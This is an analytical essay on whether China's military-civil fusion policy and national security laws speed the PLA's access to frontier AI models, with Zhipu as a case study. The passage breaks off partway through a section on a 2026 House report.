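# Does China's military-civil fusion give the People's Liberation Army faster access to leading AI models?

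## What military-civil fusion is and how the gap can be measured

Military-civil fusion is a Chinese state policy of joining civilian and defence industry, research and resources so that each side strengthens the other. On the military side, it serves the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, including the navy and air force. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

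American officials have worried about the policy since the late 2010s. In 2019 Mike Pence, then vice-president, said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military" (quoted in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 essay in The Diplomat). If Pence was right, the policy should matter a good deal for artificial intelligence, because private companies, not state arsenals, build many of the most capable systems. The PLA would get each new Chinese model automatically, while American forces would have to negotiate for access to American ones.

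The companies in question are frontier laboratories, firms that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best level in their country. American examples include OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Zhipu and the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. These firms produce a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file. Anyone with enough computing power can then download, alter and run it, and the developer cannot recall it. If the developer keeps the file, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only on the developer's terms.

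Armies care about this difference more than most customers do because they keep sensitive work on networks with no connection to the internet. A military unit can put an open-weight model on such a network without asking anyone, but it can have a closed model there only if the developer agrees to install it or is forced to.

### From integration to fusion

The idea is older than Xi. Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration" (*junmin jiehe*) in 1978, when the military sector was mostly supposed to help the civilian economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University, recounts that Deng encouraged military-linked state enterprises to make civilian and dual-use goods. Mao's policies had devastated the civilian economy, and rebuilding it came first, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil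 Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. The article adds that Chinese planners looked to American practice for approaches they could adapt.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *A Revolutionary Evolution* traces the first authoritative use of "fusion" (*junmin ronghe*) as an organising principle to Hu Jintao's report to the 2007 Party congress. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* describes how the term replaced the older one under Xi, in both the state's five-year plans and academic writing. Xi seems to have raised fusion to a national strategy in March 2015. The 2016 five-year plan had a subsection on it that listed the sea, space and cyberspace as the priority domains, but not artificial intelligence.

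In 2017 the Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director. Every province then got its own commission, with an office to do the daily work. Xi's remarks of June 2017, in China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017), stress "centralized and unified leadership" of the effort. The English text keeps the older term "integration", which is a common source of confusion. At the commission's third meeting, in March 2018, Xi emphasised lowering the barriers between the commercial economy and the defence industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies*.

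Those barriers explain much of the policy's purpose. State conglomerates have long dominated Chinese arms production, with little competition. McFaul and colleagues see fusion as an attempt to move civilian technology into the PLA and to make the defence sector more competitive, by changing procurement so that civilian firms can bid. They think the procurement reforms have had mixed results.

### The word goes, the commissions stay

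Then officials stopped using the term. Ho reported in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* that the premier's annual work report had included it since 2014 but omitted it in 2020. Xi seems to have last used it publicly in 2019. Defense One (2021) noticed that the Party's recommendations for the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021 to 2025) instead used "unity between the PLA and the people", a phrase that goes back to Mao. The Wire China (2024) found that listed companies were also obscuring the name of a state fund that invests in dual-use technology.

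The Diplomat essay attributes this to American pressure. In 2020 the Trump administration barred some Chinese students and researchers over links to fusion, then restricted investment in companies that support the PLA, so the fusion label, which had helped firms at home, began to hurt them abroad. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious, calling the reasons unclear and the aims unchanged. The timing fits the essay's account but doesn't prove the motive. The essay's organisational evidence is stronger, and makes it hard to conclude that Beijing dropped the policy. The Party Charter still listed fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision, and Shandong's provincial commission was still at work in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 five-year plan barely mentions fusion in its main text, but an appendix lists a forthcoming plan for its "deep development", which the province never released.

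Officials now talk about an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", a phrase that already appeared in the Party communiqué on the 14th plan, as quoted by the defence publisher Janes. *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025) treats it as a larger undertaking than fusion, meant to tie together the most strategic parts of the economy, technology, the military and national security across central and provincial government and the private sector. Xi first discussed it publicly in March 2023, in front of military delegates to the legislature, and very little is known about how it operates. Cheung thinks it is most likely run by the 2017 fusion commission and the Central Science and Technology Commission, which was created in 2023 and brought science policy under closer Party control (Cheung, 2025, *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*).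 McFaul and colleagues treat the integrated system as the goal of fusion, whereas Cheung treats it as fusion's successor, but the label probably makes little difference to a laboratory because the old commission seems to be still in charge.

The current plan, the 15th, runs from 2026 to 2030. Its Chapter 56 covers the integrated system but does not use the word "fusion" or name artificial intelligence. In the English of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to "improve the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from the civilian side, make military and civilian standards more compatible, and improve reporting of what the military needs. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, which works from the Chinese, translates the channel as "green channels", meaning an expedited route, and notes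 that no earlier Xi-era plan had them.

Tang reads the promise of an expedited route as an admission that the ordinary one is slow. The army's own newspaper, PLA Daily, warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or stalling in some regions. Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that fusion was "incomplete and aspirational" and would probably fall short of what the Party wanted, even while it raised the risk of technological surprise. Liao and Arostegui, writing in War on the Rocks in January 2026, blame problems entrenched in the party-state, above all a system that rewards patronage over professional merit. Although the leader and a hierarchy of commissions back the policy, there are good grounds for doubting that it works as designed.

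### Two delays

Whether the PLA gets leading models "faster" depends on where one starts counting, and two different delays are easily run together.

Laboratory lag is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Military lag is the time from a model's release to its use by the armed forces of the same country. Take some level of ability, and let A be the date on which an American laboratory first releases a model that reaches it. Let C be the date on which a Chinese laboratory does the same, and P the date on which the PLA has that Chinese model in use. Then

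P − A = (C − A) + (P − C)

The left side is the PLA's distance from the world frontier, and the right side contains the laboratory lag and the Chinese military lag. US forces have only a military lag because they buy from the American laboratories that set the frontier.

The PLA could therefore adopt Chinese models faster than US forces adopt American ones and still end up with weaker models. It gets ahead only if the American military lag exceeds the Chinese military lag by more than the laboratory lag. As a hypothetical example, if the laboratory lag is seven months and the PLA takes two months to adopt a Chinese model, it reaches a given level of ability nine months after the American release. If US forces take six months to adopt the American model, they reach that level three months before the PLA. If a slow security review or a dispute with a supplier lengthens the American delay to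 twelve months, the PLA is three months ahead, even though nothing has changed in China.

The sum has exceptions. A PLA institute that downloads an American open-weight model avoids the laboratory lag. A laboratory might also give the military a model before releasing it to anyone else, or one that it never releases, which would make the military lag negative. This early or exclusive access is the main reason to worry about fusion. If the PLA only picks up published models soon after everyone else has them, it may be quick, but it has no privileged access.

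### Where to stop the clock

A model's release date is usually easy to find. The end of the military lag is harder to date because an army acquires a model in stages. The procurement record begins with a tender, which is a published request for goods or services. Next come the award of the contract to a supplier, delivery, and finally routine use, when ordinary personnel work with the system as part of their job.

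A tender shows only that a buyer wants something, a limit that reports often overlook. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) has the word "uses" in its headline, but the procurement records it mentions, which two committees of the US House of Representatives had cited, show the PLA seeking servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The PLA may have received the servers and may now run the models on them, but the request cannot establish that.

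Award notices are firmer evidence. Those that McFaul and colleagues collected announce either a winning bid or a sole-source purchase. They list the winner and the goods, and about three-quarters also give the price. They do not show whether the product arrived or whether anyone found it useful. Because the notices are public, the collection leaves out classified contracts, and the researchers add that a firm that does well in a public tender may later win work by private invitation. Public records can therefore stop covering a supplier's contracts just as the supplier becomes important.

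Measuring the gap requires comparing the same stage of adoption in both countries. Months can pass between a tender and routine use, so comparing a Chinese tender with an American system already in daily use ignores the PLA's entire procurement process and makes its access look faster than it is. The opposite mistake is to date American access from the signing of a contract and Chinese access from proven use. Both mistakes are easy to make because the public evidence on the PLA consists largely of tenders and awards, while American forces often announce what they have put into service.

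Anyone can download an open-weight model without a contract, so a PLA engineer may have run one for weeks before any unit publishes a tender for the servers to run it at scale. For such models, the date of the first tender is only a rough marker of when an institution took an interest.

### Would it have happened anyway?

If the PLA does get leading AI models quickly, showing that fusion is the reason would still require evidence that the PLA would have got them later without it.

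The PLA can download an open-weight model the day a laboratory releases it, but so can companies outside China. Fusion therefore does not speed up access to these weights, and public release is the baseline for measuring its effect. Fusion may still speed up later steps, such as finding an integrator (a firm that installs and adapts another developer's model for a customer) with clearance to work on a military network.

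The sensible comparison is with a China that has ordinary military procurement, where the army could still buy software from private companies, as US forces do. Even then, the effects of fusion are hard to separate from those of ordinary procurement, because opening defence contracts to civilian firms was itself one of the aims of fusion. McFaul and colleagues found many suppliers without declared state ownership, but say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible. Most of those firms were founded after 2010, when Beijing was courting private suppliers and the civilian technology sector was growing enormously. Either could have produced the same pattern.

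Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, would attribute much more to military-civil fusion. Sun's example is Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou that signed a pledge in 2022 not to weaponise its machines. Two years later, Chinese state television showed its robot dogs carrying rifles in an exercise with Cambodian troops. Unitree blamed third parties for the modifications, and Sun largely believes it. No order was needed because companies drift into military supply by responding to incentives. The state offered Unitree a favoured status and tax breaks worth 75.9 million yuan (about $10.6 million) in nine months of 2025, universities with military ties bought its products, and a ministry gave its founder a seat on a standards committee alongside defence firms. In the American system, by contrast, the government becomes a buyer once a firm has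 matured.

This is a useful corrective to the idea that generals contact laboratories directly, but it does poorly on the counterfactual test. Amazon sells Unitree's consumer robot dogs, so an army could have bought them under any policy. Sun also reports that Unitree's 364-page share prospectus doesn't mention defence and takes this as evidence for the system, but a firm with no military business would have written the same prospectus. Subsidies of this kind also mostly affect the other delay, the laboratory lag. If state money helps a laboratory build better models, that lag shortens, but the handover to the PLA doesn't necessarily get faster.

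Fusion or the wider powers of the Chinese state might pass the test for the military lag through four channels. Contracts would pass if the PLA bought a model, or a working installation of one, that ordinary procurement would have blocked or delayed. Research ties would pass if military scientists obtained weights or know-how from civilian colleagues before publication. Shareholding would pass if a state investor used its stake to get the armed forces early or special access. The stake alone is not enough, since governments own shares in many companies that do nothing for their armies. Legal compulsion, the channel Pence had in mind, would make the largest difference, because it could put a closed model on a military network against the wishes of the company that built it.

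## The National Intelligence Law: can the state compel a laboratory to help the military?

People usually cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) as the basis for legal compulsion. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. According to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)*, the version in force was amended in April 2018 and, like the original, has 32 articles.

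Most debate about the law concerns one sentence in Article 7, which obliges organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work. Article 5 matters just as much for the PLA, because it determines who can invoke that duty.

### Who can ask, and for what

Article 5 counts the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police and the military intelligence agencies as "state intelligence agencies". Article 3 puts military intelligence under the Central Military Commission. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, points out that the law never names individual agencies, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which PLA units qualify. Most units presumably do not. A naval logistics office that wants a model to draft its paperwork, for example, is not an intelligence agency on any natural reading, so this law gives it no power over a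 laboratory.

Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 lets agencies doing lawful intelligence work require the organisations and citizens concerned to give "necessary" help. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean to request or to require, and Tanner (2017) translates it as "demand" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Under Article 16, officers with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take files and materials. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must later return and pay for.

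The drafting history has produced two readings of whether a private company counts as an "organisation". A draft of May 2017 named enterprises explicitly, but the final text does not. Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing and security law, treats the deletion as a concession, though he doubts that it would bring foreign businesses much relief. Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the general word to cover every type of organisation. Her reading is easier to accept, because a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense.

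Several clauses limit how intelligence officials may act, but as Tanner noticed, no clause explicitly gives a person or company the right to refuse. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully and to protect the legitimate rights of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids them to exceed their authority or disclose trade secrets, and under Article 31 officers who do so face punishment. The ban on disclosing trade secrets would not help a laboratory much, because an agency could copy a model's weights and use them without disclosing them.

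The law is vaguest about what counts as intelligence work, which it does not define. Tanner argues that Article 2, which invokes Xi's "overall" concept of national security, could extend the term to almost any economic or technological matter. Article 11 is narrower and describes the task as gathering information on harmful acts by foreign bodies or people linked to them. Even on Tanner's reading, though, the help has to serve intelligence work. Sorting intercepted messages would qualify, but planning fuel deliveries for an army brigade probably would not.

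### Data access, mobilisation and purchase

The Intelligence Law is one of many national security statutes. Sussman, writing for the data firm WireScreen, counts 16 officially designated "key" national security laws and 17 supporting regulations. One of them, the 2015 National Security Law, imposes a broader duty to help the military. Article 77, in DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), obliges citizens and organisations to give necessary support to the security services, the police and "relevant military" bodies, with no restriction to military intelligence. The duty is general, however, and the article contains no procedure for requesting support or settling a dispute about a request.

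The Data Security Law of 2021 has more practical force. Article 35 lets police and state security organs obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, after a strict approval procedure. The holder must cooperate or face a fine. The law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which seems to include a file of model weights. But Article 35 does not name the military, so a PLA unit would need a civilian agency to obtain the file and pass it on. That is at least conceivable, since Article 5 of the Intelligence Law requires the civilian and military agencies to cooperate.

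Separate laws govern requisition for national defence. The National Defence Law, revised in 2020, allows the state to requisition equipment, premises and other property for mobilisation, with compensation. Under the procedure in the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, once the leadership had ordered mobilisation, governments at county level and above could requisition civilian resources if stockpiles ran short.

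China has since replaced the 2010 text. The legislature took up a draft revision in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026), and adopted the final version in August. The new law has 82 articles and has applied since 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The grounds for mobilising now include threats to China's "development interests", as Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) points out. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) describes the wider grounds as the key change. The leadership could mobilise without a war, perhaps in response to a severe embargo on computer chips.

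CPPR, an Indian policy institute, reports that the revision adds a provision under which the state promotes the use of advanced technologies in mobilisation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, the draft is meant to make civilian technological infrastructure a base that military operations can rely on. That infrastructure would probably include AI laboratories and their data centres.

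Article 9 of the April draft, available as NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), requires organisations to complete preparatory work in peacetime. They must carry out assigned mobilisation tasks only after the state has decided to mobilise. Preparation could plausibly include telling officials how much computing power a laboratory has and how quickly the army could use it. That might shorten the military lag in a crisis, but it would not give the PLA a model beforehand.

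In ordinary purchasing, the law does not force companies to sell, so they can ignore a tender or turn down an invitation. Article 12 of the Intelligence Law similarly allows intelligence agencies to work by agreement, forming cooperative relationships with organisations and entrusting work to them. But because the agencies also have compulsory powers, a contract between a laboratory and a military intelligence agency would show neither that the laboratory was free to refuse nor that it was coerced.

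### A cyber unit asks for an unreleased model

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and has decided not to release it. A PLA cyber unit hears about the model and wants the weights so it can run the model on a network with no internet connection. China has not ordered mobilisation.

The unit must first show that it is an intelligence agency. It can make a good case under Article 5 if it collects information from foreign networks, but a weaker one if it protects the PLA's own. The distinction is blurred in practice, because a flaw that lets someone read a foreign server may also let them disable it, and the law provides no outside body to decide which purpose the unit is pursuing.

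The state would probably cite Article 14, whose "necessary support" could cover both handing over a model's weights and sending engineers to install them. Article 16 might allow officers to collect the weights themselves, if a weights file counts among the "files, materials and articles" that they may take. Article 17 fits badly because its list of things to requisition does not include software or data, and its requirement to return them makes little sense for a file that can be copied.

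The laboratory could ask to see the officers' papers, dispute that the task was intelligence work, or argue that the unreleased model was not necessary because a published one would serve. Such objections to the terms of a request could delay or narrow it, but an outright refusal would be risky. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces disciplinary action, a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and prosecution if the act is a crime. Tanner observes that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to help. The penalty would fall on a founder or an engineer, since a company cannot be detained.

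If the laboratory thought the demand unlawful, it could complain under Article 27, which requires the authorities to investigate promptly and report the result, and forbids retaliation. Tanner suspects that companies may have to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves, and finds no procedure for suspending a demand during the investigation. The laboratory therefore has no clear way to withhold the model in the meantime, though it might eventually receive compensation for property losses under Article 25.

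Lawyers for Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, have proposed a stronger remedy. According to Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, they argued in a rebuttal to critics that the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Law if the government ordered it to install spyware, and pointed to a public directory with millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from administrative acts. Those cases show that Chinese companies take officials to court, but they are poor evidence that a laboratory could sue the PLA, because the same law excludes acts of state in national defence from the courts' jurisdiction, and a PLA unit is not an ordinary administrative agency.

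Under a mobilisation order, the government could assign the laboratory a task or requisition its resources, and the dispute would be about compensation. If the unit had instead offered to buy the model, the laboratory could have named a price or declined.

### Does the wording matter?

American officials have tended to read the law as a blanket power. At a Munich conference in February 2019, Pence said that Chinese law required telecoms companies to give the security apparatus access to any data that touched their networks or equipment. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* applies the same reading to AI, saying that Article 7 obliges Chinese technology companies to cooperate with the military. Article 7 doesn't go that far, because it concerns intelligence work and most of the PLA is not an intelligence service. The US counterintelligence centre was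 more careful, warning in a notice, NCSC (2023), that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist intelligence efforts.

Tanner argues that the law's obligations are open-ended and its safeguards weak. He sees it as part of a shift from defending against foreign spies to obliging people to help China's own spies. But he also notes that earlier statutes, such as the Counterespionage Law of 2014, already contained many of the powers that alarmed the press. He expected the law's effect to depend largely on implementing rules, which he thought officials might keep secret.

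Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks that a close reading of the law misses the point because it assumes independent courts. Chinese courts, he told Reynolds, are "an arm of the state". He was responding to a legal opinion that Huawei had commissioned from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun and submitted to American regulators. According to the Financial Times, the opinion argued that Chinese law could not force the company to put backdoors in its equipment. *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, a blog post on the dispute, also quotes Clarke as saying that officials can put pressure on a company in many ways besides prosecuting it. The post records that another American law professor, Jacques deLisle, largely supported Huawei's position.

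Clarke's view has a good deal of support. Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, calls it "inconceivable" that a Chinese company could meaningfully resist a request for data or help with intelligence work, and mentions the Party's growing presence inside companies. Carlsson writes that the 2017 law confirmed an existing practice based on power relations and custom. Chinese agencies had certainly operated for decades without such a statute, and the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as the first official authorisation of intelligence in the People's Republic.

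*Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces a first-hand account of informal pressure from a technology executive named Wan, dating from when Huawei was still a small start-up. State intelligence officials told Wan that his international business created security problems and that they would send some people, whom he could treat like regular employees. He knew that other technology companies in Beijing had received the same request and was certain that Huawei had faced similar demands, though this was an inference. The officials seem not to have needed a statute to make these requests, but they wanted to place staff, not to take technology.

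If Clarke is right, the law cannot have done much to speed up the PLA's access to models, because the state could already get what it wanted before 2017. But the law's restriction to intelligence work would give laboratories little protection. A laboratory needs officials' permission to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and often depends on them for subsidies and computing power, so it has strong reason to help a general whose request the Party leadership supports.

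Clarke and Williams describe what a company can do against the state acting as a whole, but a request may come from a cyber unit, which is a small part of that state and has to compete with other parts. A ministry or provincial government that is proud of its laboratory may not want the army to take the best model, particularly if the firm would lose its foreign customers when the news came out. A reluctant laboratory could also comply slowly or hand over an older version. Informal power is therefore probably least predictable for the routine, low-level requests that would make up most military demand, and strongest when senior leaders care about a particular model.

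### Beijing's position

The Chinese government rejects the broad reading. Its fullest reply is in the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on February 18, 2019* (2019). Geng said critics quoted the duty to assist but left out the intelligence services' duties to act lawfully and respect rights. He added that Western countries had similar laws, and that China had not asked and would not ask companies to supply data stored in other countries by installing backdoors or breaking local law. Two weeks later Zhang Yesui, a spokesman for the legislature, accused Washington of "double standards" (Mo, 2019, *US using security concerns to harm Chinese companies, NPC spokesman says*).

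The comparison with Western law is partly fair. Geopolitechs notes that American surveillance law and the CLOUD Act also let the authorities collect data from private companies, and the US government has further powers to compel suppliers for defence purposes. The main difference is whether a company can challenge the state in an independent court. Tanner notes that American firms have challenged intelligence demands in federal court, whereas Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, found no independent judiciary in China able to review the state's access to data.

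Beijing's assurances also concern foreign data and foreign law, because foreign customers were the ones worried about Huawei. The government's defence of DeepSeek in February 2025, after several countries had restricted its chatbot, had the same focus. The ministry's spokesman said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, according to Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025). A military intelligence agency would break none of these promises if it used Article 14 to ask a laboratory in China for the weights of its own models.

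### No known case

There is no publicly documented case of a Chinese agency using the Intelligence Law or any related statute to obtain an AI model. Claims that the law gives the PLA early access to models therefore rest on the law's text or on the character of the Chinese state.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that such orders never happen. Article 7 obliges a company to keep secret what it knows of intelligence work, and Cory points out that no transparency rule would reveal when the state had gained access to data. Chinese courts are also unlikely to publish a dispute over such an order. The public record might look much the same whether agencies took a model every month or never took one. Agencies have no need to compel access to open-weight models.

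PLA units advertise for systems that run commercial models, which suggests that they do not usually get AI by compulsion. The advertisements provide little evidence about the rare model that a laboratory does not release. Better evidence of compulsion would be military use of a Chinese model that its developer had not yet released, or never released, together with some sign that the developer had not agreed to sell it.

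## Zhipu: a laboratory with state shareholders and military visitors

Zhipu is a Beijing company that trains the GLM family of language models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019. Its English name was Knowledge Atlas Technology until July 2026, when it became Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to the Hong Kong stock exchange notice *Change of Company English Name* (HKEX, 2026).

The company has published model weights since at least 2022 and now does so for its best models. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Zhipu released it on 16 June 2026.

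Zhipu earns most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. This work brought in 73.7% of its revenue of 724 million yuan (about $100 million) in 2025, and 84.5% the year before, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. A military unit with an isolated network needs this service, so Zhipu could supply the PLA without changing its business. The company also lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, and much of the money that has kept it going came from the state.

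### Who owns the company

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The prospectus identifies the ultimate owners of most of the larger holdings. The founders and two partnerships that hold employees' shares have agreed to vote together, and they held 30.2% of the company after the offering. The other investors include the delivery company Meituan (3.9%), the payments company Ant Group (3.7%) and a venture fund of Saudi Aramco (1.1%).

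At least nine shareholders are funds that draw most of their money from Chinese state bodies.

| Fund | Main source of state money | Stake at listing | Who runs the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | 3.57% | Private manager |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | 1.88% | State |
| Zhuhai Huafa | City of Zhuhai | 1.88% | State |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | 1.88% | Private manager |
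| Beijing AI fund | City of Beijing | 1.81% | State and a private firm jointly |
| Social Security Zhongguancun | National pension reserve | 1.52% | Private manager |
| Hangzhou Chengtou | City of Hangzhou | 1.31% | State |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | 1.13% | State |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu High-tech Zone | 1.13% | Local venture company, probably state-owned |

Together they held about 16% of Zhipu's shares. They had put in roughly 4 billion of the 8.4 billion yuan that Zhipu raised before listing, but their stake was proportionally smaller because most of them bought late, at high prices.

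The state's voting power is smaller still. Each fund is a partnership whose general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the shares, while the limited partners mostly supply money. The Tianjin fund, the largest of the nine, gets two-thirds of its capital from companies under the Wuqing district government, but a private firm with a 0.2% interest runs it. State bodies control, or jointly control, the managers of funds that hold 10 or 11% of Zhipu. That figure includes a tenth fund, whose manager belongs to the Hunan provincial government but invests mostly money from other investors.

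Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for major decisions such as issuing new shares. The founders' group can probably block such a decision, since some shareholders always don't vote. The nine state funds could block one only if attendance were poor and they all voted the same way. The prospectus treats the funds as independent of one another, which is formally true, but they all ultimately answer to governments under the same Party.

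Knowledge Atlas Technology listed nine board members or proposed members in a December 2025 filing. Three were executives and three were independent directors. Of the other three, Li Juanzi is a co-founder, and Li Jiaqing was nominated by Legend Capital, a private venture firm that also manages the pension reserve's stake. The filing does not give a nominator for the third, Wang Meng. A state fund may have filled that seat, but the founders and managers had more seats.

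Before the listing, investors also had the usual contractual rights of venture capital, including rights to information and to nominate directors. Those rights ended when trading began. A district government that owns 1% of Zhipu can now vote, propose a resolution and eventually sell, like any other 1% shareholder. It cannot sell yet because Chinese law bars pre-listing shareholders from selling for a year. The stakes have still shrunk slightly, because Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares in July 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). That was enough to reduce the nine funds' stake from 16% to about 15%.

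### What a state stake lets its holder demand

The state has several ways of buying into AI companies, and they give it quite different powers.

Most of the funds in the table are local guidance funds or closely related funds. A city or district puts public money into a partnership, often alongside private investors, to attract an industry it wants. Besides a financial return, these investors commonly ask a company to open an office, hire people or place contracts locally. Zhipu's corporate structure fits this pattern, with subsidiaries named after Tianjin, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu and a fund from each of those places among its shareholders. Local officials get promoted for bringing in this kind of business. Delivering a language model to a PLA bureau would do much less for their careers, and a district investment office has no authority over military procurement.

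Central government has its own vehicle, a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, set up in January 2025 with money from the state's semiconductor fund. A central investor of that size would be better placed than a district to tie its money to national priorities, possibly including military ones. The fund was not among Zhipu's shareholders at the listing. (The prospectus does use the short name "AI Fund", but for the Beijing municipal fund.)

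"Golden shares" give the state the most power for the least money. A state body buys a stake of typically 1%, usually in the subsidiary that holds the company's operating licences, and receives special rights with it. In 2021 an entity backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Such a director can see internal plans and object to them. Officials have used golden shares mainly to control what platforms publish. The rights depend on each agreement, so a golden share does not by itself entitle its holder to a model's weights.

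Zhipu does not seem to have had a golden share. Its ownership chart showed every subsidiary but one as wholly owned. An investment company that the prospectus calls independent held 30% of that subsidiary, far more than a golden share normally involves.

On paper, then, none of Zhipu's state shareholders could order it to give the PLA a model. The better argument for worrying about them is that Zhipu loses six yuan for every yuan it earns, so it will want to please whoever funds its next round. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a report published with another committee in November 2026, argues that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power are helping leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

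This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The July share sale aimed to raise about $4 billion, more than three times everything Zhipu had raised before its listing. The company also plans to raise 15 billion yuan on the Shanghai exchange, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). The local funds therefore matter less as a source of money. The state still has its power as a regulator, though. Knowledge Atlas Technology told its shareholders that the Shanghai issue needs approval from the securities regulator and the exchange. A company with no state shareholders would need the same approvals, so this influence has little to do with ownership.

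### The October 2024 tender

The earliest dated sign that the PLA wanted Zhipu's models is a procurement notice from October 2024. It called for GLM models to run on a military office network, where the buyer could adapt them for local use, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the House report by the Indian news agency IANS. That account does not show who won the contract or whether the system went into service.

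The time between release and tender depends on which GLM model the buyer wanted. Zhipu launched its flagship, GLM-4, in January 2024 but did not release the weights. In June it published GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model in the same family that anyone could download. If the unit wanted the small model, the tender came four months after release, and Zhipu's cooperation was helpful but not necessary. If it wanted the flagship, the interval was nine months and Zhipu had to agree to install it. The second possibility is more relevant to the military lag, because the PLA would have been seeking a closed model on an isolated network. But Zhipu sold that service to hundreds of ordinary customers, and neither interval looks like privileged early access.

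The timing also fits badly with the idea that Zhipu's state shareholders helped the military get access to its models. Most of the state money arrived in financing rounds that closed between November 2024 and May 2025, after the notice. Some of those deals were probably under negotiation by October, so the order of events isn't conclusive. But a unit that wanted an office assistant in 2024 had an obvious reason to name GLM, since it was among the best-known Chinese models and its developer specialised in private installations.

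Zhipu's accounts do not show whether it sells to the military. The prospectus describes the five largest customers for each period from 2022 to the first half of 2025 without naming them, and none is described as a military unit. But many are IT service companies, which could act as integrators for the PLA. The five largest customers accounted for less than half of revenue in 2024, so a modest military contract could also be among the hundreds of smaller ones.

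### The Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to its Entity List, which bars companies from sending American technology to listed firms without a licence. The department said they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

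The government published no evidence for its conclusion, and the notice did not identify a contract, a military customer or a model that had reached the PLA. Officials may have had secret evidence of this kind, but the stated reason would also cover a laboratory whose published research was useful to military scientists. The listing therefore adds very little to the tender as evidence of how quickly the PLA gets leading models. It did affect the laboratory lag, because a company that can't freely buy American chips has a harder time keeping up. Zhipu now puts a lot of work into running GLM on Chinese chips.

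### Visitors from the Cyberspace Force

The most serious allegation about Zhipu appeared on 20 November 2026, in a report mainly about American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. Two House committees had begun an inquiry into these companies in April, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool. The press release, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), and Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) both present the result as being about American companies' use of Chinese models. Smalley counts 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

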